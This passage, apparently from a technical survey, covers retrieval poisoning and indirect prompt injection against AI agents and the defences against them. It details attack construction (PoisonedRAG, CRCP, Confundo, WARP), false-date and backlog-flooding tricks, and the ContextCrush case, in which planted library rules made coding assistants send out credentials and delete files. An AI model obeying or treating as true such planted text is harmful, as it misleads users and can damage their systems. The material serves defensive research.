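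Boolean search lets the agent state conditions and combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, built Sieve, which lets the agent require a phrase in the title, exclude a word or set a range of dates. Sieve discards pages that fail the conditions and ranks the rest by a combination of BM25 and embeddings. The agent then fetches single sections instead of whole pages. On three sets of questions, Sieve was 0.7 to 3.1 points more accurate than the best agent that fetched whole pages, and it used 21% to 51% fewer tokens. The 0.7-point gain was on the hardest set and amounts to about six questions out of 830. The Boolean filter itself seems to help, because adding it to an otherwise identical system raised accuracy in all nine comparisons.

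The same researchers tested agents that had only shell tools such as grep. These agents did about as well as agents with BM25 search on two collections of Wikipedia articles. They answered 22.2% of questions correctly on a collection of 100,195 varied web pages, compared with 34.7% for agents with BM25. String search therefore looks better suited to a project folder or an agent's memory directory than to the web.

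Neither study included planted text, but their designs suggest what an attacker would try. The grep tool that Sen and colleagues used orders results by the number of matches, so the benefit of repeating a string doesn't level off as it does in BM25, and long files aren't penalized. The attacker must still guess the exact string the agent will search for, which is hard for an ordinary question but easy for an error message or a function name.

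A Boolean filter keeps out planted text only if the attacker can't meet its conditions, and an attacker who writes a page can choose a title and headings that match. Sieve also relaxes the conditions when no page meets them, which happened in 37% to 54% of searches. This helps it find answers, and removing it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on the web collection. But a filter meant to keep out untrusted sources should return nothing rather than relax its conditions.

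### Getting planted text into the top-k

For planted text *p* to reach the agent, it must score higher than the *k*-th best honest chunk:

$$s(q,p) > s_{(k)}(q)$$

A planted text can be retrieved without being the best match for the query, as long as it scores high enough to be among the results. The score it needs is lowest where little honest text exists, for example when this morning's update has produced a new error message. If the store refreshes quickly, the first text about the message reaches the agent whoever wrote it, even if it is a poor match.

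Research on such attacks usually starts from PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. As Munir and colleagues describe it, the attack joins two pieces of text:

$$p = S \oplus I$$

In each planted passage, *S* gets the passage retrieved and *I* states the false answer in the tone of an encyclopedia. The attacker can write the two parts separately. An attacker without access to the embedding model uses the target question as *S*, while one with access can optimize *S* with HotFlip. Five planted passages per question were enough to make the system give the attacker's answer to more than 90% of the target questions. Even millions of legitimate passages in the store don't protect the system if few of them match the question as closely as the planted ones.

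When Munir and colleagues ran the simpler form of the attack themselves, it succeeded less often. They tested 100 questions from each of three standard collections. The success rate was 67% on Natural Questions (real search queries), 87% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several articles) and 64% on MS MARCO (questions answered from web passages). The attack reduced the share of correct answers from 74–82% to 13–33%.

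On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for every question, yet a third of the attacks failed. An attack succeeds only if the planted text is retrieved and the model then bases its answer on it. Success also depended on the number of planted passages. When the system passed 50 passages to the model for each question, the attack succeeded 66% of the time with five planted passages but never with only one.

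### What chunking and reranking change

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that tests of this kind leave out two steps that real systems usually include. Researchers often treat each planted text as a single entry and pass the search results directly to the model, with no chunking or reranking. Nie and colleagues ran three earlier attacks and their own, CRCP (Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning), with and without these steps. The success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o were:

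| Attack | Without chunking and reranking | With both |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

Chunking can separate the repeated question in a PoisonedRAG passage from the false answer, leaving the answer in a chunk that matches the query poorly. Nie and colleagues measured this loss by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With the smallest chunks, the median ratio was about 0.3 for the three earlier attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. They estimate that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.7 to survive reranking. Reranking also favors passages that read as complete answers, which puts a chunk that only repeats the question at a disadvantage.

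The chunks in this test ranged from 128 characters, or about 20 words, to 512 characters. OpenAI's default chunk of 800 tokens is roughly 25 times as long as the smallest. Many planted texts would fit whole in a chunk that size, so chunking probably protects a store with ordinary chunks less than the table suggests.

In CRCP, a language model first drafts a text meant to read like an encyclopedia entry. The attacker's software then cuts the draft in many ways and scores the pieces with its own embedding model and reranker. It replaces words to raise those scores and to make them depend less on where the cuts fall. The attacker wants each piece, on its own, to match the question, read as a complete answer and contain the false claim. In the main version of the attack, the attacker has open models of the same type as the target's, but not the target's own models or chunk settings.

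It is unclear which part of the method matters most. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranker's score from the optimization lowers success the most, but in their table success falls to 56% without that score and to 43% without the part that keeps each chunk on topic. In another table, giving the reranker's score a small weight produced 45% success, worse than leaving it out. In both tables, optimizing for retrieval alone gives about 14%, close to the result for PoisonedRAG.

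Hu and colleagues' attack, Confundo, assumes a weaker attacker, who can neither query the target system nor see any part of it. They trained a small language model to write planted texts, and rewarded it when stand-in search models matched a text to the question and a stand-in language model gave the false answer. They cut each text at a random point during training and based the reward on the more effective piece, so the model learned to write texts that still work when chunking splits them. They also trained it on reworded questions, which matters because agents write their own queries.

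The target system used 128-token chunks and gave the model three of them. With one planted text of about 31 words per question, Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. When the researchers reworded the questions, Confundo's success fell by 7%, while that of earlier attacks fell by 40% to 50%. When Confundo was not trained to handle chunking and rewording, search still retrieved 91% of its planted texts, but its success fell to about 60%. One likely reason is that chunking can separate the false answer from the fragment that matches the question.

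Confundo kept a success rate of 78% when Hu and colleagues added a reranker. Their reranker only changed the order of the retrieved chunks, so a planted chunk still reached the model. Older attacks collapsed in the CRCP tests by Nie and colleagues, where the reranker dropped some of the results. A reranker protects an agent much better if it can exclude a chunk, though CRCP succeeded against that kind too.

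### Which settings matter

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They estimated each setting's effect on an attack across all the combinations.

Planted text reached the results most often with BM25. It did so 4 percentage points less often with embedding search, and 17 points less often with a graph-based method that follows links between related documents. Attack success was also lower than with BM25, by 7 points for embedding search and 14 for the graph-based method. But the planted texts opened with a sentence containing the question and repeated its key words, which raises their BM25 scores. BM25 and embedding search both retrieved Confundo's texts nearly every time, so embedding search's advantage may disappear against an attacker who prepares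 for it.

Returning five chunks instead of two raised the chance that a planted one would be among them by 9 percentage points. A larger *k* makes it easier for planted text to be retrieved, but it also gives the model more legitimate text to compare it with. Munir and colleagues found that a single planted passage had no effect when 50 passages were retrieved. The best *k* therefore depends on whether the extra chunks are legitimate, which depends on how many texts the attacker can plant.

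Pereira and colleagues also added a second copy of the whole collection. When this copy was clean, planted text ranked about 1.7 places lower and attacks succeeded 4 points less often. When the copy also contained the planted text, attacks succeeded 6 points more often than with a clean copy. An operator who mirrors a forum into a second store may therefore double how often the fraudster's text appears in the results.

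Chunk length hardly mattered, but the researchers compared only 512 and 768 tokens, both long enough to hold a whole planted paragraph. This fits the explanation that chunking stops an attack mainly when the chunks are shorter than the planted text. The choice of language model that wrote the answers had the largest single effect on attack success, 17 points. The study had no reranker, so it can't show whether one would have changed the factors' order of importance.

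### When newer text ranks higher

A store that holds both the old "password only" page and its correction needs some way to prefer the correction. One simple method is to reduce a chunk's score as it ages:

$$s' = s \cdot 2^{-a/h}$$

Here *s* is the original score, *a* is the chunk's age and *h* is the time it takes the score to halve. Suppose *h* is 180 days, and the company last changed its page on remote access 360 days ago. If the page's similarity to the query is 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.20. The fraudster's post from this morning keeps its full score, so it ranks higher if its similarity is above 0.20, whereas without the adjustment it would need more than 0.80.

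How easily an attacker can exploit a preference for recent text depends on which date the software uses. The author of a page can put a false date on it or in its metadata. A modification date from the source is little better, because changing a comma may be enough to renew it. The store's own record of when it first received a text is much harder to falsify. But even with an accurate date, a new fraudulent post has an advantage over a correct page that nobody has needed to change for a year.

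Date filters have the same weakness. An agent using a system like Sieve can request only pages published after a certain date. The filter removes correctly dated older pages but lets through a planted page with a false recent date. The planted page then competes with fewer pages for a place in the top-k results.

A reranker may respond to dates even if nobody designed it to, because its input includes any date printed in the text. An operator can measure this by reranking the same passages with only the dates changed and comparing the ranks. If a later date moves a passage up, the operator can remove dates before reranking, though this would also hide useful information when a question asks about current events.

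Comparing dates only between versions of the same document is safer. The correction then replaces the old manual page because both came from the company's publishing system under the same address. The fraudster's post is not a version of that page, so being newer gives it no advantage.

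## How a model reads retrieved text as fact or as instruction

Once a search returns a planted chunk, its effect depends on how the agent's software uses it. Ordinary code may compare the chunk with other text, or a model may read it as a factual claim or follow it as an instruction. Text that does little harm when code compares it can be dangerous when a model obeys it.

### A slang list used in three ways

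Suppose a social network runs a moderation agent. Users keep coining words to get drug sales past its filters, so every night software refreshes a list of new slang from a dictionary site that anyone can edit. Each entry has a term, a short definition and a category.

In the simplest design, code checks whether a post contains a term from the dictionary and sends any match to human reviewers. If someone adds "good morning" to the dictionary, and one in 200 of the network's 2 million daily posts contains the phrase, reviewers get 10,000 harmless posts the next day. Replacing a real term with a misspelling lets posts that use the real term get through.

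The damage is limited because an entry affects only posts that contain its string, and the code can only send matches to reviewers. The operator can also test each new entry on yesterday's posts and see, for example, that "good morning" matches 10,000 of them. A missing term is harder to notice because it produces no matches. These limits hold only if the code treats entries as literal strings. Many filters also accept patterns, in which some characters stand for "any text", and a single pattern can match every post or take so long to evaluate that the filter stalls.

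In a second design, a model judges each post, and the software gives it the definitions of any listed terms in the post. A planted entry can now supply a false meaning. The model may approve advertisements for a drug if the entry defines the dealers' code word as a brand of sneaker, or delete a fan club's posts if it defines the club's nickname as a slur. The harm is mostly limited to posts that contain the term, and the rest of the post may reveal the true meaning. What the model learned in training could also contradict a false definition, but not for the newly coined words that the list exists to define.

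In a third design, a developer pastes the whole list into the model's prompt as guidance. Someone can then write a "definition" that tells the model how to treat posts from a certain account. If the model follows that instruction, the entry affects even posts that contain no slang. The agent's permissions limit the damage, so an agent that can suspend accounts or message users could do far more harm than one that can only flag posts. The same can happen in the second design, because a definition is free text and the model may treat it as an instruction even though the developer meant it as reference. Pasting in the whole list as guidance makes this more likely and puts the planted entry in the prompt for every post.

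Term matching usually isn't a safe way to search, because the model still reads whatever BM25 or grep finds. The slang list is harmless only as long as no model reads its entries. A developer could easily expose a model to them by accident, for example by adding the matching definition to a prompt so that the agent can explain why it flagged a post.

Claims and instructions also overlap. A manual consists largely of instructions to customers, and a support agent that can change settings is supposed to act on them, so it could not do its job if it ignored every instruction in retrieved text. The fraudster's forum post, which tells customers to ring his number, is both an instruction and a false claim about whose number it is, and the agent does harm just by repeating it.

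### Planted claims on forum pages

Zhang and colleagues used an attack they call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning) to test how far a planted claim can spread. They attacked deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding Mexican food. They chose topics on which forum advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web questions in general.

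Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, got 17% to 23% of their web addresses from sites where the public supplies the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 question groups had such a page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. A comment planted on such a page can reach many users, even if they word their questions differently.

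The researchers did not post anything on the real web. They put software between the agents and the search service, and it added about 13 words to the result for one frequently retrieved page. The added words promoted an invented product or business. Search results typically show about 25 words of each page, so the addition made up roughly a third of what the agent saw of that page, but only 0.1% to 3.1% of all the text it received. The share of reports that name the invented business is

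$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[M \mid E]$$

where *E* means that the agent received the altered result and *M* that its report named the business. The results with one altered page were:

| Agent | Received the altered result | Named the business, if it received the result | Named the business, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

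The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of all generated reports, but this range matches the middle column, which excludes runs where the agent never received the planted text. The share of all runs is 22–37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page. It rose to 33–46% with three altered pages.

Longer pages weakened the attack but did not stop it. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The agents named the business in 30–53% of the runs in which they received an altered thread, or 18–31% of all runs.

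How often agents passed on a recommendation also depended on its subject. They passed on a recommendation for an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency. Each figure comes from only a few runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of an unknown currency.

After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then planted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist and ran 460 questions adapted from related forums through Co-STORM. The agent received the recommendation in 99 of the 460 runs and named the compound in 46 (10% of all runs).

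All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept false text as fact. The researchers could not attack commercial agents without posting false text on the live web, so they only counted those agents' citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with public contributions, and OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4%. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, but citations don't include everything an agent read.

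The most direct defence is to drop such sites from the results. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM, which stops attacks through those sites but not through other editable sites or hacked pages. They say that blocking lowers quality, but the loss they measured was tiny. A grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the sources became slightly less varied. The researchers argue that these measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and would hardly detect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a customer with an odd technical fault may find the only useful answer on a forum. But it means that nobody has measured the real harm from blocking, which could be small for some topics and large for others.

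Automatic detection did worse. One common filter looks for high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The planted sentences were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so this filter would discard the genuine posts first. The researchers also compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found them very similar, although their baseline, the similarity between clean reports on different questions, was weak. In practice, an operator has no clean report to compare with. The researchers estimated that having a model screen every page from public-contribution sites would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening all pages would add 33–61%, but they did not test whether screening would work.

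### How system design changes what the model believes

An attacker can add an invented restaurant to a list of real ones without contradicting anything, but has a harder task when the retrieved text also contains the correct answer. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested the harder case with 921 factual questions, chosen because a search of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages returned correct evidence among the top ten. Korn planted one false passage per question and gave the questions to four systems, all built on GPT-5-mini.

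The simplest system searches once and answers from ten passages. An agent can search any number of times. MADAM-RAG, a debate system, gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue, and another copy writes the answer. A recursive language model gets the full text of every article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to inspect and compare them.

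Korn used two kinds of planted passage. One simply stated the wrong answer in an ordinary encyclopedia style. The other, from an earlier attack called CorruptRAG-AK, opened with the question so that searches would return it, and claimed that sources giving the correct answer were out of date. The attack figures below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage:

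| System | Correct without an attack | Plain contradiction succeeds | "Outdated sources" attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Letting the model search again cut the success of the stronger attack almost by half and raised the median response time only from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. The recursive system resisted best but took 79.5 seconds. It also read far more unpoisoned text, so one false passage had less influence, and Korn can't tell how much of its advantage comes from this rather than from its way of comparing passages. The debate system's result is weak evidence about debate in general, because Korn's version differs from the original design and gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack.

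The "outdated sources" passages had two possible advantages over the plain ones. Searches returned them nearly every time, compared with about 61.5% for plain passages in every system except the recursive one. They might also have been more convincing once the model read them. To separate the two, Korn looked at the questions for which searches had returned both kinds of passage, a set he calls $Q_\cap$. Writing *ASR* for the attack success rate, he defined

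$$\text{Content effect} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{outdated}}(Q_\cap) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q_\cap)$$

and attributed the rest of the total difference to retrieval. For the single-search system, the total difference of 50.2 percentage points splits into 32.2 points for content and 18.0 for retrieval. For the agent the split is 30.2 and 4.3, and for the recursive system 8.2 and 0.2. Only in the debate system did retrieval account for the whole difference.

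Persuasive framing therefore seems to have mattered more than retrieval in three of the four systems. The comparison is imperfect because the more successful passages also opened with the question, which may have influenced the model as well as the search software. The study used one model and one set of questions. The model had probably learned many of the answers in training, which would have helped it reject false ones, but it would not have that help with a company's private settings.

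The framing that worked so well, that earlier information is out of date, is hard to guard against in a store that updates quickly, because honest corrections use it too. The company's rewritten manual page might well say that earlier advice on remote access is out of date, and a model trained to distrust such notices would keep recommending "password only". The store's own record of which page replaced which is a safer guide than the wording of the pages.

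A successful attack can also undermine the user's trust in the right answer. When the agent in Korn's test gave a wrong answer, it repeated words from the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the single-search system. Korn estimates that systems gave the correct answer and also warned the user of a conflict in only about 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the system. This estimate corrects for errors by the model that classified the answers.

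### When the model follows planted text

In a direct prompt injection, a user types a malicious instruction into a chat. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines an indirect injection as one where an attacker puts the instruction in outside material, such as a web page or document, that the model processes while working for someone else. Retrieval stores are a natural place for such material. An older benchmark tested 30 agents with 1,054 indirect injections, and one agent built on GPT-4 obeyed roughly one in four, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

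Many such tests skip the search by placing the planted text directly in the model's context, or by having the user ask for the very email that contains it. In a real search, the planted text may not be retrieved, because an instruction to an agent seldom resembles a customer's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that unmodified planted instructions never reached the top results for ordinary queries in 11 standard collections. When they added a short string tuned to the embedding model, searches returned the instructions almost every time. The tuning required only the kind of access that an embedding service sells to its customers, so an operator can't rely on search to leave out irrelevant instructions.

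The outcome depended heavily on the task and the system. Some harmful actions almost always failed, while others nearly always succeeded. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A comparison between two set-ups may stay useful for longer. A single GPT-4o agent hardly ever carried out one type of harmful action, but a team of agents built on the same model usually did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that acted had little reason for suspicion because it had received the request from a teammate and had seen neither the planted text nor the user's question. They also adapted the planted text for the team, which may explain part of the difference.

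In early 2026, Context7, the registry that supplies coding agents with current library documentation, had a flaw of this kind. It let the owner of a library add rules for AI assistants on how to use the library. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the service delivered these rules unchanged. An attacker could register a library, add malicious rules and wait for a developer's assistant to request the documentation. The rules then arrived through a channel the developer had approved, and the assistant could act on them with its existing access to the developer's machine. Noma Labs, which found the flaw and named it ContextCrush, demonstrated that a poisoned entry could make an assistant send credentials to an attacker and then delete local files.

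The researchers disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash, the company that runs Context7, began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitizes the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its record, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), on 18 August. It covers Context7 through version 2.1.2.

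The magazine calls the flaw critical, while the record lists a medium score of 6.4 from the security company VulnCheck. The database had no score of its own yet. VulnCheck's breakdown lists no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to connected systems, so Upstash could have checked its own servers for damage and found none.

The documentation in a poisoned entry could have been accurate and up to date, so fetching it more often would not have helped. The service also cannot strip out every instruction, because the feature exists to pass them on. A filter has to let through a rule that recommends a newer function and stop one that sends files elsewhere, and an attacker can try different wordings until one passes.

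### Ways to stop a model from obeying stored text

The easiest defence is to mark the retrieved text in the model's context. Software puts special characters around the text or alters it recognizably, and the developer tells the model in its instructions that marked text is only data. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

But an attacker can imitate the markers. Ordinary programs solve this by escaping, which alters marker-like characters in the data so that the program doesn't treat them as a boundary. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that escaping works less well with language models, which may treat an altered or approximate marker as a real one. They tested six models with text that imitated the boundaries between fields of data. The text deceived the models in 31.3%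 to 43.3% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% when the data described a web page. Markers around retrieved text may well have the same weakness.

Developers can also train a model to rank its sources, so that their own instructions take priority over retrieved text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that this also leaves some risk, and that most tests used standalone models, not deployed agents. A newer training method, RETA, teaches the model to judge retrieved text by whether it serves the user's task, instead of by whether it looks like a known attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) tested RETA against six adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text to get past the defence. The attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model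 and 3.75% against another, and no single attack reached 10%.

These are good results, but attackers can repeat their attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. An operator might accept this risk for an agent that only drafts answers, but probably not for one that can delete customers' files.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can also be badly misleading. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks against the same set-up succeeded 28.0% of the time. Attacks also tended to work better when the user's request was vague. A customer who asks "what should I change?" leaves more for retrieved text to fill in than one who asks for the name of a particular menu.

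*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models distinguish instructions from data internally, even when their behaviour doesn't reflect the difference. The paper's detector, AEGIS, looks for signs of an instruction in the signals inside the model, and it outperformed the detectors it was compared with. Because AEGIS needs access to those signals, a customer who rents a closed model couldn't add it.

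A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed, a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and a privileged model has the tools but can't read the text. The quarantined model can store a summary for the software to show to the user, but the privileged model can't read that summary either. This works for summarizing emails but not for the support agent, which has to read the manual to know which setting to change.

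In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Their shopping agent turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. An instruction hidden in a review can't reach the model that makes the purchase, because a number from 0 to 10 can't hold a sentence. A long enough list of numbers could spell one out, so the researchers also limit the length of lists. No attack succeeded in their three case studies, on shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs.

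This protection doesn't depend on whether a model recognizes an attack. The moderation agent could use it too. Code would store the slang terms and match them against posts, while a quarantined model would read each definition and return one category from a fixed list. The moderating model would see that a post contains a term in the category "drugs" but not the term's definition. This design loses nuance. If a word means a drug in one city and a sandwich in another, the moderating model will treat both uses alike unless the designer has provided a field for places.

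Dividing a system into several agents gives no such protection unless the designer restricts what passes between them. In the team of agents that Chang and colleagues tested, the separation may even have helped the attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar case in which an instruction hidden in a database passes from one agent to another.

### Why a false claim still gets through

Choi and colleagues give a notation that helps to show what these defences leave open. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for trusted data, such as the sender's name that an email program fills in, and *U* for untrusted data, such as the body of the email. An attacker adds a text *p* to *U*. In a successful prompt injection, the model *G* responds almost as if *p* were part of its instructions:

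$$G(I,\,T,\,U\oplus p)\approx G(I\oplus p,\,T,\,U)$$

In the attack that the researchers call agent data injection, the model responds as if *p* were trusted data:

$$G(I,\,T,\,U\oplus p)\approx G(I,\,T\oplus p,\,U)$$

In data injection, the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on forged records. In one demonstration, a public comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and coding agents acted on it. With current agent defences in place, ordinary prompt injection succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50.0%. In the support example, the fraudster might format his forum post so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate entry from the official manual. A source label inside the context is therefore weak evidence of where a passage came from. Code with access to the store's own records can check the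 source without relying on the model's reading.

A plain false claim works without any of this. The text stays in *U*, and the model correctly identifies it as a forum post but still treats it as true. Marking the fraudster's phone number as data changes nothing, because it is data. Training a model to refuse instructions from retrieved text doesn't help either, because the claim contains no instructions. A fake review that praises a product gets a 10 for support, and the quarantined model passes this number on unchanged. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading inputs from the threat they address, because such inputs don't change the agent's task.

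Restricting the output can still limit what a false claim achieves. If the support agent can only choose from settings the company has approved, and "password only" is not among them, no forum post can make the agent select it. Code can also insert the official support number into every answer that needs one and remove any other number. These methods work for facts the company knows in advance and can write into the software, but the agent searches a store mainly for other facts. For those, somebody has to check whether the text is true.

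## Admitting new content before or after it is checked

Checking a new text takes time, and the store's operator has to decide whether the agent can find the text in the meantime. An admission policy is the rule for when a new item becomes searchable. If the company's correction has to wait for a check, customers keep getting the old advice until the check ends. But admitting everything immediately lets the agent find the fraudster's forum post before anyone has looked at it.

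Xu and colleagues compared four admission policies in a store that takes in new text continuously. Their checks take seconds or less, so their results don't settle whether to hold text back for hours or days.

### From arrival to deletion

Suppose the fraudster posts his phone number on the forum, and the checking software passes the post by mistake:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Arrival: the post reaches the store |
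| 9:00:02 | First visibility: a search can return it |
| 9:00:40 | The checker passes it |
| 14:00:00 | Detection: a customer complains, and staff identify the post |
| 14:05:00 | Containment: searches stop returning it |
| 2:00:00 the next day | Purge: software deletes it from the live store |

The freshness delay is 2 seconds. Unvetted exposure is the time during which an item is searchable but not yet checked:

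$$E_u = t_{\text{exit}} - t_{\text{visible}}$$

Here $t_{\text{exit}}$ is the moment when searches stop returning the item as unchecked, because it has passed, failed or run out of time. For this post, unvetted exposure lasts 38 seconds. Poisoning exposure is the time during which searches can return a poisoned item, checked or not:

$$E_p = t_{\text{contain}} - t_{\text{poison visible}}$$

For the same post, it lasts 5 hours, 4 minutes and 58 seconds, counted from when the poisoned text becomes searchable. If someone adds the poisoned text by editing a legitimate page, that may be long after the page itself became searchable.

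An operator who looked only at how quickly the store checks new text would see 38 seconds and miss the five hours in which customers could get the fraudulent number. Faster checking shortens unvetted exposure, but poisoning exposure gets shorter only if the checker recognizes the post as fraudulent or someone notices the mistake sooner.

Xu and colleagues also separate containment from purge. They define recovery as the time from detection to purge, which is 12 hours in this example. Five minutes after detection, searches can no longer return the post, so the agent is safe from it from then on.

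### Four admission policies

The simplest policy is to admit everything unchecked, as in the refresh cycle Prajapati describes. Poisoned text then stays searchable until someone happens to notice it.

An operator can instead make an item searchable only after it passes a check. Unvetted exposure is then zero, but the freshness delay includes the check and any wait for the checker. One form of this policy is a list of approved documents with their hashes, which was the most effective measure tested in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026). Agent memory can have a similar gate. The one in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) rejects, quarantines, rewrites or allows each new note. Quarantined notes stay in memory but are inactive.

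A gate that is too strict makes the store useless. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a memory gate rejected all 23 candidate notes, including two from poisoned queries, which kept the memory clean but left it empty.

A third option is to make the item searchable at once and check it later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends monitoring an agent's memory after each write to catch unsafe notes before the agent acts on them. Whether the monitor is quick enough depends on how soon the agent next searches its memory and how many notes are waiting to be checked.

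The policy that Xu and colleagues propose also makes an item searchable at once, but if the checker hasn't approved it by a deadline, searches stop returning it until the checker does.

| Policy | When honest text becomes searchable | How long unchecked text stays searchable | What happens if the checker stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit unchecked | At once | Indefinitely | Nothing changes |
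| Check first | After the check | Never searchable | No new text appears |
| Check later | At once | Until the check | All new text stays searchable |
| Deadline | At once | Until the check or the deadline | New text appears briefly, then disappears |

The policies differ most when new text arrives faster than the checker can handle it. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zhu, 2025) describes a store that takes in more than 900 documents a second, with a total delay of under 15 milliseconds. The detector that Xu and colleagues tested needs about 26 milliseconds for a typical item, so one copy could check about 38 items a second. About 24 copies would need to run in parallel to keep up with that store, and the check alone would take longer than all the other processing.

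An attacker could also create a backlog deliberately by submitting a lot of harmless text. Suppose the checkers can handle 1,000 items a second, and an attacker raises the intake from 900 to 1,200 for one minute. By the end of that minute, 12,000 items are waiting and a new arrival waits 12 seconds. The queue takes another two minutes to clear. The flood delays honest corrections if the operator checks items before admitting them, and gives a poisoned item more time in the search results if the operator checks them afterward.

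### How the deadline works

Under the deadline policy, a new item starts as provisional, and searches can return it. If the checker approves it in time, it becomes trusted and stays searchable. If the deadline passes first, it becomes hidden, which means it stays in the store but searches leave it out. A late approval moves it directly from hidden to trusted. If evidence against a trusted item turns up, the operator can revoke the item, and searches then leave it out.

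The checker approves an item only if its source and its content each pass, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted account. Until the deadline, provisional items, including the fraudster's post, are ranked on equal terms with trusted ones.

When a check finishes close to its deadline, Xu and colleagues judge whether it was on time by when the store records the result. If the checker reaches its decision after 0.99 seconds but the store records it after 1.01, a 1-second deadline has passed, and the item becomes hidden before it becomes trusted. Without this rule, a slow checker could keep an item visible for longer by reporting that it had finished on time.

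An item can be provisional only once, so it can't build up exposure by alternating between provisional and hidden. But this rule applies to each item separately. If the fraudster submits a slightly different copy of his post every second, each copy is visible for a second and one of them is always searchable. An operator would also need to limit how many provisional items one source can have, which helps only if the fraudster can't easily open more accounts.

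The software that enforces the deadline must not share a queue with the checker. If the same workers check items and hide expired ones, taking jobs in order, then 5 seconds of waiting checks delay an order to hide the fraudster's post by 5 seconds. The deadline then fails during a backlog, when the operator needs it. Xu and colleagues therefore use a separate timer, which hides an item by changing one mark in its record, without waiting for a check or a deletion.

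They tested both arrangements in an in-memory program with a fifty-fold checking backlog. Unvetted exposure was about equal to the deadline with a separate timer and 50 times the deadline with a shared queue. They repeated the comparison on Milvus Lite, a small version of the Milvus database for embeddings, with a backlog of about 5 seconds. Exposure was again equal to the deadline with a separate timer, but about five times the deadline with a shared queue.

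Many databases let an operator give entries an expiry time, but expired entries can still appear in search results. According to AWS's *Why aren't the items with expired Time to Live deleted*, a background process in Amazon's DynamoDB database typically deletes expired items within a few days. The process may not run when the database is busy, and until it does, searches still return expired items unless the developer filters them out. Weaviate's *Time to live (TTL)* describes a scheduled job that deletes expired entries, with a minimum entry lifetime of 60 seconds. An optional setting excludes expired entries from results before the job runs.

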